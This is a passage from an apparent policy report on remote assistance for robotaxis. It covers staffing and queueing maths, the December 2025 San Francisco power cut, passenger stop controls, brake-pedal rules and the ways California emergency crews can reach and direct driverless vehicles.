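Waymo measures its workers' accuracy and speed, and Motional also records how long it takes to resolve a request. Timing responses can tempt workers to rush, and none of the letters explains how managers weigh speed against accuracy.

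### Why the companies won't say how often workers help

All seven companies declined to say how often their vehicles get help. Waymo and Tesla call the information a trade secret, and Waymo argues that it would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. Nuro says that detailed answers could create security weaknesses or compromise privacy. May Mobility says that its rate keeps changing as the technology improves, and that companies count requests differently, so the figures could mislead. Motional does say that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 percent now. These shares show that the mix of problems has changed, but not whether workers help more or less often.

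Waymo also argues that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of performance because the cars resolve most of them on their own. That objection is fair, but Markey also asked for the proportion of sessions in which a worker's input changed the vehicle's driving plan. That figure would largely avoid the problem, and Waymo withheld it too. May Mobility's point about different ways of counting is a reason for regulators to set a common definition, so that companies could publish comparable numbers.

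Outsiders can't work out the rate from what Waymo publishes. With 70 workers on duty at all times, Waymo has 11,760 hours of remote work a week. If each answer took 30 seconds and the workers never paused, they could give about 1.4 million answers a week, or roughly three and a half for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. The true number must be lower, but the staffing figures don't show how much lower.

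Markey also asked for details of crashes and near-misses in which a worker's advice had played a part. Motional replied that it had none. Waymo declined to answer, five weeks after its car had passed the bus in Austin on a worker's advice. The NTSB published its account of the worker's wrong advice two weeks later.

Companies' secrecy about how often remote workers give wrong answers is more worrying than their secrecy about how often vehicles request help. A fleet that often requests help and nearly always receives the right answer may be safer than one that seldom does, so a rule that rewarded companies for fewer requests could push them to let vehicles proceed without help they need. Regulators would learn more from the number of answers that changed a vehicle's behaviour and the share of those that were wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that the senator had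 asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing a bill to set standards for location, delay, qualifications and reporting.

### Who is allowed to drive from a distance

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that permits remote driving, which its letter describes as a last resort. The worker can take control only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 miles an hour, and the car's software then limits the speed to 10 miles an hour. The software also checks the connection quality before accepting commands. Tesla says it permits remote driving because a worker can move a badly placed car at once, without waiting for police or a field technician.

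Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool for moving a stopped car from the edge of a fast road onto the shoulder. A specially trained worker can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle. Nobody has used the tool outside training. Whether this counts as driving under Shi and colleagues' test depends on whether the car's planner can still change or reject the movement. Waymo says in its letter that the car generally remains in control, but it doesn't specify whether the planner can do this when the tool is in use.

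Remote driving is also a business in itself. Vay, which develops the technology, operates remotely driven cars in Las Vegas. Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025, under rules that last five years.

### Driving with a delayed picture

A remote driver sees where the car was a moment ago. The car has to capture and compress the video and send it over a mobile network before it appears on the driver's screen, and the driver's command then has to travel back. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 3.5 metres, most of its own length, during a delay of 250 milliseconds.

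| Speed | 100 ms | 250 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 km/h (10 mph) | 0.4 m | 1.1 m | 2.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.4 m | 3.5 m | 6.9 m |
| 130 km/h | 3.6 m | 9.0 m | 18.1 m |

This distance is in addition to what the car covers during the driver's ordinary reaction time. The delays in both directions add up. If someone tried to drive over a link like Motional's, with a delay of 300 milliseconds for the picture and 80 for the command, a car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel 5.3 metres before the command reached the brakes, even if the driver reacted instantly.

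Delay also makes steering harder. A driver who sees the car drifting left turns the wheel to the right but sees no change at first, so the driver turns it further and the car swings too far. People can learn to allow for a steady delay by making smaller corrections and waiting, but this is harder when the delay varies, as it does on a busy mobile network. Markey's staff cite research from 2019 suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

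Remote drivers also get less information than a driver in the car. They depend on camera images and can't feel the car brake, lean or run over something (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025, *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*). Poor video quality makes it even harder to keep track of the surroundings.

Software in the car can make up for some of this. Hans and Walter describe "shared control", in which the vehicle evaluates the remote driver's commands and overrides any that would cause a collision, for instance by braking. The same division of work has made emergency braking successful in ordinary cars.

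### How remote drivers improve with practice

Most research on remote driving has used simulators or closed tracks, often with untrained people. Hans and colleagues instead analysed Vay's remote drives on public streets in Las Vegas between August 2023 and October 2024. The remote drivers sat at a station with three screens and controlled Kia electric cars, sometimes with a safety driver in the car and sometimes with nobody.

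The study measured each driver's average speed and counted harsh events, such as braking at more than 2.5 metres per second squared. Drivers got faster with experience, particularly over their first 300 kilometres, and levelled off at 21 to 25 kilometres an hour from about 400 kilometres. Their control of the car improved up to 600 kilometres. Drivers with detailed training on the area where they would work did better than those with other kinds of training.

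These results suggest that ordinary driving experience isn't enough, and that a new remote driver is likely to need several hundred kilometres of practice. This is a serious problem for a robotaxi company that uses remote driving only in rare emergencies, because its workers would hardly ever practise on real roads.

The study is less informative about safety. Distance per minute depends on traffic lights and congestion as well as skill, and a driver can raise it by being less cautious. Harsh braking usually suggests that the driver noticed a hazard late, but it is the right response when a child runs into the road. Hans and Walter both worked for Vay, which has an interest in showing that remote driving works, but its data also made it possible to study driving on real streets.

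### When the connection fails

A remote driver who loses the connection can no longer control the car. Companies can use several mobile networks at once, but they don't control the masts or how many other people use them, so they can't guarantee that a connection will hold. The car must therefore be able to stop safely without the driver.

Braking in a straight line may not be safe when a remotely driven car loses its connection. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) shares several authors with earlier work that simulated this on a city street with another car behind. The researchers varied how hard the first car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that straight-line braking could be unsafe under their assumptions. A car in roadworks might also stop where workers or lorries need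 to pass, or hit someone before it stopped.

An automated driving system may not be a reliable backup when a remote driver loses the connection. Brettin and colleagues point out that a vehicle often needs a remote driver because it has reached the limit of its operating conditions. Suppose its software can't handle a construction site, so a remote driver steers it through. If the connection fails halfway, the remote driver can't control the vehicle, and nothing on board can be relied on to bring it to a safe stop, because the software wasn't designed for that environment.

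One proposal would allow remote driving only where the vehicle can still make a safe stop by itself, using a separate system built for that purpose. A company would then have to show that the vehicle can stop safely when the connection fails, rather than that the connection will never fail, which is nearly impossible to prove. Stopping safely in a construction site should be easier than driving through one, since the vehicle needs only a short clear path and doesn't have to understand the whole layout. It still has to detect people, barriers and traffic behind it, so the proposal could rule out some of the places where companies most want remote drivers.

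The same problem weakens Hans and Walter's argument that remote driving is better than remote assistance. They consider a driverless lorry that travels mostly on motorways between depots, and argue that a remote driver can take over before the lorry reaches a difficult stretch and drive it for miles on a road without lane markings. They say a remote assistant can help only after the lorry has stopped, which may hold up traffic. They accept that assistance tolerates a weaker network and is good enough for predictable places such as toll stations.

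They exaggerate the need to stop, since Waymo's cars request advice while moving. But they are right that advice alone can't get a vehicle through miles of road that its software can't drive. A remote driver could, but the vehicle would then depend on the network at motorway speed, where it is least able to keep itself safe if the connection fails. Tesla avoids most of this danger by keeping its remotely driven cars slow. At 10 miles an hour, a car that loses its connection can stop in little more than a metre on a dry road once the brakes take hold.

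## How many vehicles one supervisor can serve

A robotaxi company saves money when one remote worker can help dozens of cars that each need help only briefly, but it saves little if every car still has its own remote driver. Waymo has 70 workers on duty for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If many cars need help in the same minute, most of them will have to wait.

### Workload and waiting

How long a car waits depends on the number of workers and on how much work the fleet creates:

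- The request rate is the number of requests that the fleet sends in an hour.
- The handling time is how long one request occupies a worker, including the time needed to understand the scene.
- The workload is the request rate multiplied by the handling time, which gives the average number of workers who are busy.
- The waiting time runs from the moment a car sends a request until a worker starts on it.

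Suppose that each of 1,000 vehicles asks for help once an hour and each answer takes a minute. The requests would keep about 16.7 workers busy (1,000 × 1/60). Seventeen workers could keep up if the requests came at regular intervals, but requests bunch together by chance, so some vehicles would wait at busy times and some workers would be idle at quiet times.

Call centres have the same problem, and estimate their staffing with a formula called Erlang C. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes its use for teams of remote operators. The formula gives P, the chance that a new request has to wait:

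P = X / (S + X)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + a³/3! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)!

X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

Here a is the workload, c is the number of workers, and the exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. S is the sum of the relative likelihoods of having anywhere from 0 to c − 1 requests in progress, which covers every case where at least one worker is free. X is the relative likelihood that every worker is busy. P is therefore the share of the time when nobody is free.

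| Workers | Share of time each is busy | Chance of waiting | Average wait, all requests | Average wait, those that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 93% | 67% | 30 s | 45 s |
| 20 | 83% | 34% | 6 s | 18 s |
| 25 | 67% | 4% | 0.3 s | 7 s |

Going from 18 workers to 20 halves the chance that a car's request has to wait and cuts the average wait by four-fifths. With 25 workers, hardly any requests wait, but each worker is idle for a third of the shift. If a manager cuts the team to 18 to reduce that idle time, two-thirds of requests will have to wait.

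Large fleets need fewer workers per car. By the same formula, a fleet of 100 cars needs five workers to keep the chance of waiting below 4 percent, or one for every 20 cars. A fleet of 1,000 needs 25, or one for every 40. This gives a company a reason to serve all its cities from one shared team.

### The ratios that companies and regulators use

Published ratios are hard to compare because they are based on different counts of staff. Waymo's figure is based on people on duty. Filling one post around the clock takes about four full-time employees, so 70 posts would need nearly 300 people, or one for every ten cars. Goldman Sachs estimates that there are now six vehicles for each remote operations worker and that there could be 26 by 2035, according to Wong's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. If the bank counted everyone on the payroll, its estimate is closer to Waymo's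 figure than it looks.

According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, partly because they feared job losses among taxi drivers, but have since loosened the rule. The site also takes Waymo's ratio of 70 workers to 3,000 cars as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of driving situations alone. If all 3,000 cars were on the road, the workers could give each one at most 84 seconds of attention an hour, so they can't be driving the cars. But a worker can answer a question about a school bus in a few seconds, so the ratio doesn't show how many important decisions people make.

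A remote driver can serve far fewer vehicles because each one occupies the driver for much longer. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) models lorries that remote drivers steer for part of each trip. In the model, using six drivers for every ten lorries saved 40 percent of the labour cost. With five drivers for every ten lorries, the average wait could be kept below 20 minutes, which is acceptable for a parked lorry but not for a taxi with a passenger.

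Better software lowers the request rate but may change the work that remains. Remote workers at Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told Wong that its cars now drive around street-cleaning trucks that once prompted a request. The workers now spend more time on passengers, such as calming one frightened by an ordinary U-turn. A phone call like that could easily last longer than a question about a truck, so halving requests may not halve the workload.

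### When every car asks at once

Now suppose something makes each of the 1,000 cars request help ten times as often. Requests arrive at 10,000 an hour, 20 workers clear 1,200, and the queue grows by 8,800 an hour. The formula gives a waiting time only when the number of workers exceeds the workload, which is now 167.

The queue can't grow at that speed for long, because a waiting car doesn't send new questions. The fleet would settle at about 880 cars stopped and 120 moving. Each car would drive for about six minutes, then send a question and be stuck for about 44 minutes.

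Erlang C can't predict such a surge, because it assumes that requests are independent: one car's request doesn't make another's more likely. If requests were independent, a fleet averaging 1,000 an hour would nearly always send between about 900 and 1,100, and would practically never send 10,000. But a single power cut, storm or software fault can cause hundreds of cars to request help at once.

*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models requests that arrive in groups rather than one at a time, and applies the result to remote operators for a driverless taxi fleet. It sets the number of operators in proportion to the size of the batch, so that demand exceeds the team's capacity only one time in a thousand. Under this rule, an event that affects twice as many cars requires about twice as many operators. A large fleet then loses much of its staffing advantage, particularly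 if its cars are concentrated in one city.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns, but sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, and waits until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had far fewer cars.

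The timeline combines a filing by Waymo (2026) to California's Public Utilities Commission with city records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
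| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation climb well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire engine, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
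| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about Waymo's cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Both KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number of Waymo cars in the area. After over 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops.

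The timing of the requests seems to have done more harm than their number. As a rough estimate, if all 7,000 crossings had required a one-minute check, spread evenly over the six hours before Waymo suspended service, the checks would have kept about 20 workers busy. Waymo reported having 70 on duty two months later. But the actual requests came in what Waymo calls "a concentrated spike", and a worker probably needed longer than usual to judge a crowded junction without working traffic lights.

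The delays also caused further delays. A car waiting for an answer blocked the traffic behind it, which could include other robotaxis. According to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and the internet, workers may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam. That is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately. Suspending the service didn't end the problem, because cars returning to the depot could still meet traffic lights that were out.

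The same surge delayed answers on Waymo's phone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. It cautions that staff had more urgent work than recording incidents, and that the effects of the power cut are hard to separate from those of the cars.

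Safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports his criticism of management, because Waymo knew about dark traffic signals nearly six hours before it suspended service. But the design also contributed, because the cars were meant to wait in the road for an answer, and that rule became more dangerous as the fleet grew.

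Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer requests. According to SFCTA, the company has given the dispatchers on its emergency line more training and created a system for prioritising problems. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said they could add remote workers when demand rises, but would not say how many.

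The blackout marker removes only the question that caused the trouble. An earthquake would raise other questions, about cracked roads, fallen wires and closed bridges, and the company may not have prepared for them.

### Preventing requests or adding workers

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) studies motorway merging, in which a car can't wait as it can at a dark traffic signal. In the paper's model, automated cars join a single-lane motorway that they share with human drivers, and a remote supervisor takes control of a merge if it could become dangerous.

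The test for danger is deliberately cautious. It asks whether the merging car and a car on the motorway could both reach the merge point within the next few seconds if they accelerated as hard as possible. The distance that a car could cover is

d = vt + ½At²

where v is its present speed, A its maximum acceleration and t the time allowed for a supervisor to take over, which the researchers put at five to eight seconds. A car travelling at 25 metres a second that can gain 1 metre a second every second could cover 137.5 metres in five seconds. If the merge point lies within that distance for both cars, the system calls a supervisor.

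A merge can't wait in a queue, so if every supervisor is busy, it goes ahead unsupervised. Hickert and colleagues therefore use a different formula, known as Erlang's loss formula:

L = (aᶜ/c!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ/c!)

L is the share of requests that arrive when no worker is free, a is again the workload, and c is again the number of workers. In the illustrative fleet of 1,000 cars, 20 workers would miss about 8 percent of requests and 25 would miss about 1.3 percent.

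The researchers then compared cars that don't communicate, cars that share their plans, and cars that share their plans and cooperate. A cooperating car on the motorway slows down to hold back the traffic behind it, or speeds up to leave a gap, so that the merge never becomes dangerous enough to need a supervisor. When 30 percent of vehicles were automated, a team of supervisors covered just over 90 percent of the risky merges without cooperation and 99.9999 percent with it.

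Hickert and colleagues conclude that "preventing the need for supervision is more powerful than having more supervisors". More automated cars required more supervisors when the cars did not communicate, but if they cooperated, each supervisor could look after more of them as their share of the traffic grew, because more cars could make room for each other.

The result depends on cars arriving at the slip roads independently, the motorway flowing freely, and cooperating cars being able to make room without endangering the traffic behind. The model measures whether a supervisor is available and assumes that the supervisor can take over a moving car and drive it as safely as an attentive driver could. Network delay and the slow takeovers seen in other studies make that assumption doubtful at motorway speed.

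Hiring more workers can reduce waiting as much as preventing requests does. In the illustrative fleet, the chance of waiting falls from 34 percent to about 4 percent whether the team grows from 20 workers to 25 or requests fall by a quarter. Prevention did much better in the merging model because cooperation removed a large part of the workload. Prevention also helps more in an emergency, because one message can stop hundreds of cars from sending the same request, whereas extra workers have to reach their desks and then handle the requests one by one.

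### Planning for a surge

If all 829 cars in San Francisco had each sent one question at the same moment, and each answer took a minute, 70 workers would have needed about 12 minutes to answer them all, even if no car in any other city needed help. Through staffing alone, answering them within two minutes, when California starts to count a stop as a stoppage, would have taken about 415 workers. With one worker for every two cars, most of the saving from sharing workers between cars would be eliminated.

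A company can reduce the harm by having its cars wait somewhere safe. When hail hit Beijing in September 2025, Pony.ai's cars pulled over by themselves. A remote worker then spent several hours checking them and calling passengers, according to Wong. The work was hectic, but the queue didn't hold up traffic. A car that reaches a dark junction could also look for a space at the kerb before asking for help, though a crowded street may not have one.

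Cutting needless questions helps on ordinary days as well as in a crisis, but a company first has to identify them. It could check how often workers' answers changed what the cars were about to do. If workers confirmed the car's plan at 9,999 of 10,000 dark traffic signals, the question would add little except delay, unless the remaining case was serious. The company should apply a stricter test to questions about school buses, given what happened in Austin.

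Priority rules can protect the people whom a delay would hurt most, though they don't shorten the queue. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 hourly requests concern cars blocking an ambulance or a fire engine. If the 20 workers always take these first, these requests wait about five seconds on average, but the other cars wait even longer. Someone has to set the order, and *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) gives this job to a fleet manager, who watches all the vehicles and passes requests to remote operators. Each operator deals with only one vehicle at a time, because someone helping one car can't also keep track of the fleet.

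Spare staff are still necessary, since no company can foresee every question. The emergency line in particular needs dedicated staff, so that a surge in requests from cars can't tie them up. On-call workers would help with a forecast storm, but a sudden power cut might be over before they logged in.

A regulator could also limit the number of cars in one area to what the team can handle when they all ask at once:

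Largest fleet = workers available × time allowed ÷ handling time

If each answer takes one minute, 70 workers can answer 140 cars in two minutes, so the limit is 140 cars. If a company could show that only one car in ten would need to ask, the limit would rise to 1,400. Such a rule would reward companies for preventing requests as well as for hiring workers, but the regulator would have to test the company's figure in a drill, because a lower figure would let the company run more cars.

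Koopman and the engineer Missy Cummings have both called for extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size (Reuters, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2025). San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its current rulemaking. The commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), published in September, covers permits, airports and vehicles without driver's controls, but sets no requirements for remote staffing or power cuts. The proceeding remains open.

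## Passengers, police and rescue crews who can stop or direct the vehicle

Passengers, police officers and rescue crews don't work for the company that runs a driverless vehicle, but they sometimes need to stop it or tell it where to go. They often have information that the vehicle lacks, such as that a passenger is about to be sick or that a wall may fall into the street. Police and firefighters may also have legal authority over traffic, in which case the vehicle has to follow their directions even if they conflict with its software's plan or a remote worker's instructions.

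Passengers, police and rescue crews can stop or direct an ordinary taxi by speaking to the driver. A robotaxi company has to replace that conversation with buttons, telephone lines and electronic messages.

### What a passenger can request

A robotaxi passenger can typically change the destination, ask the car to pull over or call the company's support staff through a cabin screen or phone app. Changing the destination carries little risk, because the car keeps driving while it works out a new route and can reject an address outside its operating conditions. A call to support is more useful when the passenger doesn't know what is wrong. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's current rules for driverless services, requires a two-way link so that remote staff can talk to passengers if a failure puts anyone in danger or stops the vehicle from working as intended.

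A request to stop is harder to handle, because stopping at once can cause a crash. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 30 miles an hour with another car one second behind it. If the robotaxi brakes at 0.92 g, it stops in 10 metres. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the robotaxi at about 25 miles an hour. If the robotaxi instead slows at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, it needs 45 metres to stop, but the driver behind can avoid a collision by braking only slightly harder than the robotaxi.

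Other drivers do run into automated cars. The California State Assembly's briefing paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites research in which rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the state between 2018 and 2022. That figure doesn't show how many of the cars had braked without good reason. But federal regulators investigated Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, over inappropriate hard braking, and closed the case in 2024 after Cruise recalled its software.

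A car can treat the passenger's button as a request for a safe stop. It confirms the request so that the passenger doesn't try to open the door. It then looks for a space out of traffic, signals, slows down and pulls in. If it finds no space within a short distance, it can stop in its lane with its hazard lights on, though never on a railway crossing. California already requires companies to explain how their vehicles make a controlled stop after a dangerous failure, either by moving clear of traffic where practicable or by continuing to a suitable place. A car can use the same routine when a passenger asks it to stop.

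This is too slow if the cabin is filling with smoke. The passenger then needs something like the emergency lever SAE International suggests, which stops the car in its path even though another vehicle could hit it from behind.

### Passengers who fall asleep

A sleeping passenger can't press any button, and a worker watching on a screen may find it hard to tell sleep from a medical emergency. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) reported in July on the resulting false alarms. One rider, Ditto Kasendar, fell asleep going home late at night from a birthday party and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK.

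Needless 911 calls about unresponsive passengers waste rescue crews' time, but ignoring a passenger who has had a stroke or an overdose could be fatal. A company could reduce false alarms by turning on the cabin lights and sounding a loud chime, then having a worker speak to the passenger, and calling 911 only if the passenger still doesn't respond. The worker would also need to look at the passenger through a cabin camera, which many people would dislike.

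### Robotaxis without a steering wheel or brake pedal

On 30 July 2026 federal regulators cleared Zoox to charge for rides in a vehicle with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel, subject to state and local approval. Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had offered promises but no data to show the vehicles were safe, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

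A month earlier, NHTSA had proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement as well. Under the proposal, described in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, a vehicle that no human will ever drive would not need hand or foot brakes, but it would still have to stop within the same distance as other cars. Its brakes would also have to respond to a system on board, so a company couldn't build a vehicle that only someone outside it could stop.

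Sidley Austin's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that companies must still meet the existing brake standard or obtain an exemption until a final rule takes effect. Transport Topics reported that it was unclear whether regulators would also change the rules on steering wheels. In 2024, General Motors abandoned its Origin, a vehicle without certain manual controls, partly because of regulatory uncertainty.

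The law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that passengers given a brake pedal could press it by accident or on purpose and interfere with the driving system. A passenger who stamped on it at 30 miles an hour could cause the rear-end collision described above. Passengers may also have a poor view of the traffic, especially if they face backwards.

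AAMVA (2026), the association of North American officials who license drivers and enforce vehicle law, argued for keeping the brake pedal in its comments to NHTSA. It said passengers and rescue crews need manual brakes in an emergency, especially when the vehicle is not working. It also objected that NHTSA "is taking no position" on how a passenger should be able to order a stop, and asked the agency to settle this before letting companies remove the pedal. TTD (2026), the transport unions' federation, urged NHTSA to withdraw the proposal.

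Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different emergencies. While the driving software works, a passenger is safer requesting a stop than using a pedal, because the car can pull over at a suitable time and place. If the software has failed, it may not respond to the request. A separate emergency button could bypass the software and apply the brakes at a fixed, moderate rate. AAMVA is therefore right that NHTSA should decide what passengers get in place of the pedal before it removes the pedal requirement.

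### Blocked fire engines and ambulances

Police and rescue crews have had trouble with driverless cars for years. In January 2023 San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the state to refuse Waymo permission to run a commercial service throughout the city. It cited 911 calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic for minutes or hours. That August, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. The company then agreed to halve its fleet. California passed a law in 2024 in response to such incidents. Land Line, a trade publication for lorry drivers, reports that the incidents included cars impeding fire engines at several scenes and driving into crime scenes.

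The best official figures come from the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, when Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, recorded that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. According to the California State Assembly, the mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company clear its cars off the streets.

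Nobody has a reliable count of how often driverless cars block emergency crews. The California DMV used to learn about stranded cars from social media and news reports. Companies must now report every "vehicle immobilization" and state how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene, and whether it stopped on railway tracks.

But the definition covers only cars that can't continue driving and need someone to retrieve them or drive them away. During the power cut, more than 96 percent of the 1,593 long stops ended with the car driving off by itself, so only about 60 would appear in the new reports. A car that blocked a fire engine for four minutes and then drove off by itself would not appear. A better definition would include any stop that delayed an emergency vehicle, however it ended.

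### How crews reach a vehicle in California

The 2024 law gives officials several ways to control driverless cars. Its main duties took effect on 1 July 2026, and the DMV's regulations repeat most of them.

| Channel | What the official does | Time limit for the company | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures, lights and sirens | Directs the car as if it had a driver | No fixed limit | The car doesn't recognise the signal |
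| Emergency telephone line | Calls the company | 30 seconds to pick up | The car stays where it is after someone answers |
| Voice link on the car | Speaks to a remote worker through the car | 30 seconds to reach a worker | The official must be near the car |
| Moving the car | Drives it, or tells a remote worker where to move it | No fixed limit | The car has no controls or has broken down |
| Area order | Sends a message closing an area to the fleet | Two minutes to instruct the fleet | Cars already inside take longer to leave |

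Gestures and sirens are the fastest way to direct an automated vehicle because nobody has to contact the company. Companies must certify that their systems are designed to follow state and local traffic law, which includes making way for emergency vehicles. Microphones can pick up a siren and cameras can detect flashing lights, but gestures are harder to interpret. An officer's raised hand may be meant for one lane, for a pedestrian or for everybody. One of the incidents behind the California freeway ban that Paoletto reported involved a Waymo car that tried to pass highway patrol officers as they slowed traffic.

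If police direct a driverless lorry onto a detour, its remote worker must follow their directions. But if the detour would break a height or weight limit, which the company may know and the officer may not, California's DMV requires the company to make sure the lorry can park legally while someone checks whether it can take the route safely. The worker also can't rely only on an ordinary mapping program, which may not show where a lorry of that size can legally go.

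Waymo already had a 24-hour telephone line in 2018, when callers identified a car by the number on its windows, according to Government Fleet's *How Police Will Interact with Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). The law adds a deadline, requiring someone who knows the situation of every vehicle to answer within 30 seconds, according to the text published by FindLaw. During the power cut, an overloaded line had kept one dispatcher waiting for 53 minutes.

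The deadline covers only how quickly someone answers. A worker who picks up after 20 seconds but takes ten minutes to move the car out of a fire engine's way has still met it. The state could also measure the time from the call until the crew can get past, and publish the results for each company.

Once officials reach a remote worker, that worker must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The law doesn't require every car to have an override system that lets someone on the scene move it, but if a car has one, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. Heavy lorries are exempt from the duties to provide a voice link and override access, although their operators must still have a telephone line and obey area orders.

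Passengers, police and rescue crews are less able to stop or direct a car without a steering wheel. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the department's rules, treats a remote driver as the substitute for a human driver at the scene. But Zoox told Senator Markey that its workers do not drive remotely. A rescue crew blocked by a Zoox vehicle that could no longer drive itself would probably have to wait for the company's field staff or a tow truck.

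An area order lets officials direct a whole fleet at once. A dispatcher, police officer or other first responder sends the company a street address, junction or map coordinates, and the length of time its vehicles must stay away. The company then has two minutes to instruct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Officials can extend the order if the emergency lasts longer.

The law allows two minutes for sending the instruction but sets no deadline for clearing the area. A car half a mile inside the zone would need another two minutes to get out at 15 miles an hour, even with nothing in its way. The California DMV announced that cars inside a zone must leave and that no others may enter. But after some respondents to its consultation complained that a draft went further than the law, it narrowed the definition in its regulations to a duty to issue the instruction. The department can still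 restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate a closure.

Leaving isn't always safest, either. If the only way out crosses fire hoses or uses the lane that ambulances need, a car does less harm by parking at the kerb. Officials could avoid this problem if the message let them choose between "leave", "stay out" and "park where you are".

### Texas and the federal proposal

Texas also adopted rules in 2026 after robotaxis had blocked emergency crews. The rules require companies to have licences and emergency response plans, and strengthen oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A good plan prevents delays that companies can't prevent just by answering the telephone quickly. California's plans must now explain how to approach a vehicle safely, tell whether it is driving itself, immobilise it if it has an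 override system, and disconnect its power. Firefighters need to know this before they arrive at a burning car, and it will be harder to learn if every company's vehicle works differently.

Congress could set federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through active crime scenes and backing up traffic at junctions, as Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed on 28 July 2026 (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). San Francisco's mayor joined him for the announcement, which followed several incidents in the city in which Waymo cars had stalled or run out of battery and needed towing, most notoriously during gridlock on the Fourth of July.

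### False orders, stalking and surveillance

Anyone who can pass for an official could use the same channels to cause harm. A false area order could strand passengers or keep robotaxis out of a neighbourhood. A stalker posing as a police officer could persuade a remote worker to stop a car, unlock its doors or reveal where its passenger is going.

California's law lets many kinds of official send area orders by "commonly available communication methods" but doesn't specify how a company should check who sent one. Companies must certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against cyber-attacks and "false vehicle control commands". Those defences may not help if a worker believes a forged email and sends the fleet a genuine command.

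When officials notify a company that they want to start sending area orders, the company has by law 30 business days to give them the information they need. It could use that time to set up a check on who is sending orders, by registering each dispatch centre and issuing it with a digital key. If an order then came from an unregistered sender, the company would call the dispatch centre on its known number.

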